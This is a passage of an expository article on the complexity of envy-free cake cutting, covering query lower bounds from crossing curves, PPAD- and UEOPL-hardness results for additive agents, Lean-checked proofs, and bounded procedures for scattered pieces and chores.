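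In Mackenzie and Suzuki's version, the curves mostly follow separate horizontal lines. At each point on the path between its two ends, one of the curves detours from its line towards the neighbouring points on the path. It usually doesn't cross the other curve there, because the other curve is also making a detour and has left a gap in its line. At the end of the path there is no detour to leave a gap, so the curves cross exactly once.

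There are N² points, and a detour can take about N steps, so each curve has about N³ steps. We need to probe only one point to find where a curve is at a particular time, apart from one extra probe at the start.

### From curves to cake

The curves are easiest to encode in a cake if a longer piece can be worth less than a shorter one. Hollender and colleagues encode them using three agents with the same values. Each agent values a piece at nearly its length, so the cuts must be close to 1/3 and 2/3. Near these points, small differences in value depend on the curves.

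The position of the first cut sets a time on the red curve, which is then at a point (r₁, r₂). The position of the second cut sets a time on the blue curve, which is then at (b₁, b₂). Near 1/3 and 2/3, after suitable rescaling, the pieces have the following values:

| Left piece | Middle piece | Right piece |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ + r₂ | r₁ + b₂ | b₁ + b₂ |

The value of a piece depends only on its endpoints. Because the agents are identical, a division is envy-free only if all three pieces have the same value. The left and middle pieces have equal value only if r₂ = b₂, and the middle and right pieces only if r₁ = b₁. The two curves are then at the same point, so an envy-free division gives a point where they cross. This method needs non-monotone values because the sum of the coordinates may fall along a curve even as the piece gets longer.

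Hollender and colleagues conclude that the number of value queries for three agents can grow like a power of 1/ε when their values are non-monotone. If the values are monotone, log²(1/ε) queries are enough.

Hollender and Rubinstein had already proved a similar lower bound for four agents with non-monotone values. They also showed that the agents may need to exchange a number of bits that grows like a power of 1/ε, even if each agent knows all of their own values and can send any message about them.

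### Seven agents with additive values

Identical agents are easy to satisfy if their values are additive, because we can cut the cake into pieces they value equally. A hard example therefore needs agents who disagree, and it has to work whichever agent gets which piece. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations*, did this by giving each piece a number that they call its price, although no money is involved.

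Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each value a piece at its price plus a personal amount. Each has two pieces tied for the highest personal amount: pieces 1 and 2 for Ana, 2 and 3 for Ben, and 3 and 1 for Cleo. If nobody is envious, the price of Ana's piece must be at least as high as the prices of pieces 1 and 2, because no piece has a higher personal amount for her than those two. The same is true for Ben with pieces 2 and 3, and for Cleo with pieces 3 and 1.

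Let the prices be p₁, p₂ and p₃. The agents' pieces have these three prices in some order, so

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≥ max(p₁, p₂) + max(p₂, p₃) + max(p₃, p₁).

The three terms on the right are at least p₁, p₂ and p₃ respectively, so each must equal its lower bound. Therefore p₂ ≤ p₁, p₃ ≤ p₂ and p₁ ≤ p₃, so all three prices are equal. This argument doesn't depend on who got which piece. If we allow a little envy, the prices are nearly equal.

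Mackenzie and Suzuki adapt this idea to seven agents. The second and fifth of the six cuts set the times on the red and blue curves, and the agents' values near these cuts depend slightly on the curves. The values are additive, and the prices can be nearly equal only if the two curves are nearly at the same point. Any division with little enough envy therefore reveals the end of the hidden path.

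We also have to check that a question about the cake doesn't reveal too much, since its answer is an exact real number and could contain a lot of information. The value of an interval depends on at most one point of a curve for each of its two ends. For a cut question, we can narrow the answer to a short stretch of cake without any probes, and this stretch depends on at most two points of the hidden path problem. So a constant number of probes is enough to answer any question.

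A procedure that asks Q questions can therefore find the end of the path with at most a constant times Q probes. Finding the end takes N − 1 probes in the worst case, so Q must be at least a constant times N. The curves have about N³ steps, and we need ε to be about 1/N³ to locate the crossing. This makes N about ε^(−1/3), so the procedure must ask at least a constant times ε^(−1/3) questions.

### What Lean has checked

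Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified Mackenzie and Suzuki's lower bound for seven or more agents and their algorithms for four and five. It hasn't checked the extension of the lower bound to random procedures. It has checked the main constructions for their running-time results, but not the extension to every type of input the paper allows. In one step of the proof for seven agents, the paper uses a theorem by Hollender and colleagues, while the Lean proof constructs the crossing curves directly.

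Mackenzie and Suzuki write that two AI systems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, developed the proofs, wrote most of the paper and produced the Lean version. The researchers organised the work, suggested ideas and decided which approaches to pursue. They ran many copies of the systems at once, some looking for proofs and others for mistakes. The systems also worked on the case of six agents but didn't settle it.

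### Few questions, long calculations

The number of questions doesn't include the calculations done between them. For n agents with additive values, about n/ε questions are always enough, but using the answers to work out where to cut may take far longer.

A lower bound on the number of questions doesn't prove that the calculation is slow, because a computer with a complete description of the agents' values can analyze it directly instead of asking questions.

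Suppose each agent's value density is constant between a few known breakpoints. For any fixed number of agents, a 2017 method by Alijani and colleagues efficiently finds an exact envy-free division. It tries every order of the agents and every way the cuts can fall between the breakpoints. In each case, the cut positions must satisfy a set of linear inequalities to avoid envy, and a computer can solve these quickly.

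"Efficiently" here means in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Writing ε = 10⁻²⁰ takes only about 20 digits, so a method that takes 10²⁰ steps is not efficient.

### What PPAD measures

We usually show that a problem is hard by proving that it is NP-hard, but this works best for questions that could have the answer no. An envy-free division always exists when the agents can receive their pieces in any order, so we need a different measure of difficulty for finding one. If we fix the agents' left-to-right order in advance, an envy-free division may not exist, and Kawase and colleagues report that deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

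The walk through a triangle in the proof of Sperner's lemma suggests a method. In any room, we need only the labels at its three corners to find the doors. We can also tell which way we are going, because someone who enters with the 1 on their left and the 2 on their right will have them on the same sides at every later door. But the walk can be long. If each side of the triangle is divided into N equal parts, the triangle contains N² rooms, and we may have to visit a large share of them. Each move is easy, but the whole walk is infeasible when N has 20 digits.

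The End-of-Line problem models this situation. We have a huge network of one-way paths and a short program that gives the next and previous points for any point we choose. We know a point where one path starts and must find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because the path from our starting point can't go on forever or return to a point it has already visited.

PPAD is the class of search problems that we can efficiently convert into End-of-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if we can efficiently convert End-of-Line, and therefore every problem in PPAD, into it. A PPAD-hard problem that is itself in PPAD is called PPAD-complete. One example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows an efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem, and an efficient method for one would give us efficient methods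 for all of them.

UEOPL (Unique End of Potential Line) is a smaller class within PPAD. It concerns networks that are meant to have only one path, with a number that increases at every step. The path can still be extremely long, and knowing the number at each point doesn't let us skip ahead.

UEOPL-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, but still substantial. An efficient method for a UEOPL-hard problem could also be used to solve simple stochastic games, which are two-player games with chance moves. Researchers have sought an efficient method for solving these games for decades.

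### From general preferences to additive values

Deng, Qi and Saberi turned the Simmons–Su proof into an efficient conversion, which shows that finding an approximate contiguous division is in PPAD. They also proved that the problem is PPAD-complete if an agent's favourite piece may depend on the whole division. Such preferences allow a lot of freedom in building hard examples, because moving a cut elsewhere in the cake can change an agent's opinion of a piece.

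Hollender and Rubinstein proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for four identical agents who value each piece on its own but may prefer a shorter piece. Their approach no longer seems to work with three agents, where there are only two cuts. Hollender and colleagues instead used the crossing curves to show that this case is UEOPL-hard.

In October 2026, Kawase and colleagues proved that finding an approximate contiguous division for agents with additive values is PPAD-complete when the number of agents, n, is part of the input. This holds even if each agent's value density has only two levels, one twice the other, and at most six breakpoints, and the allowed error ε shrinks only like 1/n⁴.

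Their proof starts from a game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 1. Each player's preference depends on the sum of the numbers chosen by certain other players. The player wants to choose 1 if that sum is less than ½ and 0 if it is more than ½. Finding numbers that approximately satisfy everyone is PPAD-hard.

Each player has one cut in the cake, whose position represents the player's number, and a group of pieces. The price of each piece in the group is its length plus the player's number. All prices must be nearly equal, so a higher number makes the pieces in that player's group shorter. If Ana influences Ben, Kawase and colleagues put extra pieces from Ana's group to the left of Ben's cut. When Ana's number rises, these pieces shrink and Ben's cut moves left, which lowers his number. An approximately envy-free division therefore gives a solution to the game.

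The same result holds for dividing a chore into connected parts without compensation. In this case, the pieces in a player's group get longer as the player's number increases, so the construction reverses the arrangement of the groups.

Kawase and colleagues also consider indivisible items arranged in a row. Each agent must get a block of consecutive items, and any envy must disappear if we ignore one item. They show that finding such an allocation is PPAD-complete, both for desirable items and for chores. The result for chores confirms a conjecture by Bilò, Loebl and Vinci.

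### A fixed number of agents

For a fixed number of additive agents, the method of Alijani and colleagues is efficient when the input lists every breakpoint, so hard examples need a more compact way to describe values. Mackenzie and Suzuki use short programs that calculate the value of any interval. Such a program can describe a density with far more breakpoints than we could list.

| Agents | Difficulty with values given by short programs |
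|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | Polynomial time, even for monotone values |
| 6 | Unknown |
| 7 to 12 | UEOPL-hard, even for additive values |
| 13 or more | PPAD-complete, even for additive values |

The polynomial-time result also requires a known limit on how fast an interval's value can change when its ends move.

The proof for seven agents again encodes two crossing curves in the cake. With thirteen agents, the cake can encode a PPAD-complete version of the Brouwer fixed-point problem in a square. The division problem is in PPAD for any fixed number of agents, so it is PPAD-complete for thirteen. It isn't known whether it is also PPAD-complete for seven to twelve.

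### Bad cakes and rent

Dividing a wholly bad cake is equivalent to splitting rent under Su's general conditions. In *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023) proved that finding an exact solution is in PPAD if the agents' values are piecewise linear. Earlier research hadn't established how hard this general rent problem was, even for approximate solutions. The paper also gives a similar proof for exact division of a good cake.

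Membership in PPAD limits how hard a problem can be, so it doesn't show that splitting rent is hard. When tenants have quasi-linear utilities, a computer can find envy-free rents quickly.

Finding an exact solution can't be in PPAD if the solutions involve irrational numbers, which can't be written as fractions. This can happen even with two agents. For example, if both have Betty's value density of 2x, the only envy-free cut is at 1/√2. If the agents' value functions are piecewise linear, some exact solution always consists of fractions.

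### If agents can receive scattered pieces

Exact division is possible with finitely many questions if an agent's share can consist of several intervals. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published a procedure for any number of agents in 1995, and Peterson and Su adapted it to chores in *N-Person Envy-Free Chore Division* (2009). Both procedures always stop, but the number of steps depends on the agents' values and can be arbitrarily large, even for four agents.

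Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a procedure for cake in 2016 with a limit that depends only on the number of agents, n. The limit was a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. Sina Dehghani and colleagues proved in 2018 that chores also have a limit of this kind. In 2026, researchers reduced these limits sharply:

- Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, need at most 2ⁿ times a fixed power of n questions for cake.
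- Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*, need at most nⁿ times cⁿ questions for chores, where c is a constant.
- Farhadi and Hajiaghayi also give random procedures for both problems that need about n¹² log n questions on average. They prove that the average must be at least on the order of n² in the worst case.

For n ≥ 3 agents with mixed tastes, Farhadi and Hajiaghayi show that no function of n alone bounds the average number of questions needed to find a contiguous envy-free division, even when one exists. Large good and bad values can cancel out in the agents' answers, so after any number of questions there may still be a short stretch of cake that every envy-free division has to split.

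Scattered pieces don't help when chores or rooms must stay whole, because there are no trimmings to share out. Peterson and Su's procedure adds parts of a chore from a reserve instead of trimming, so they assume that chores can be divided infinitely, for example by splitting the time spent on them.
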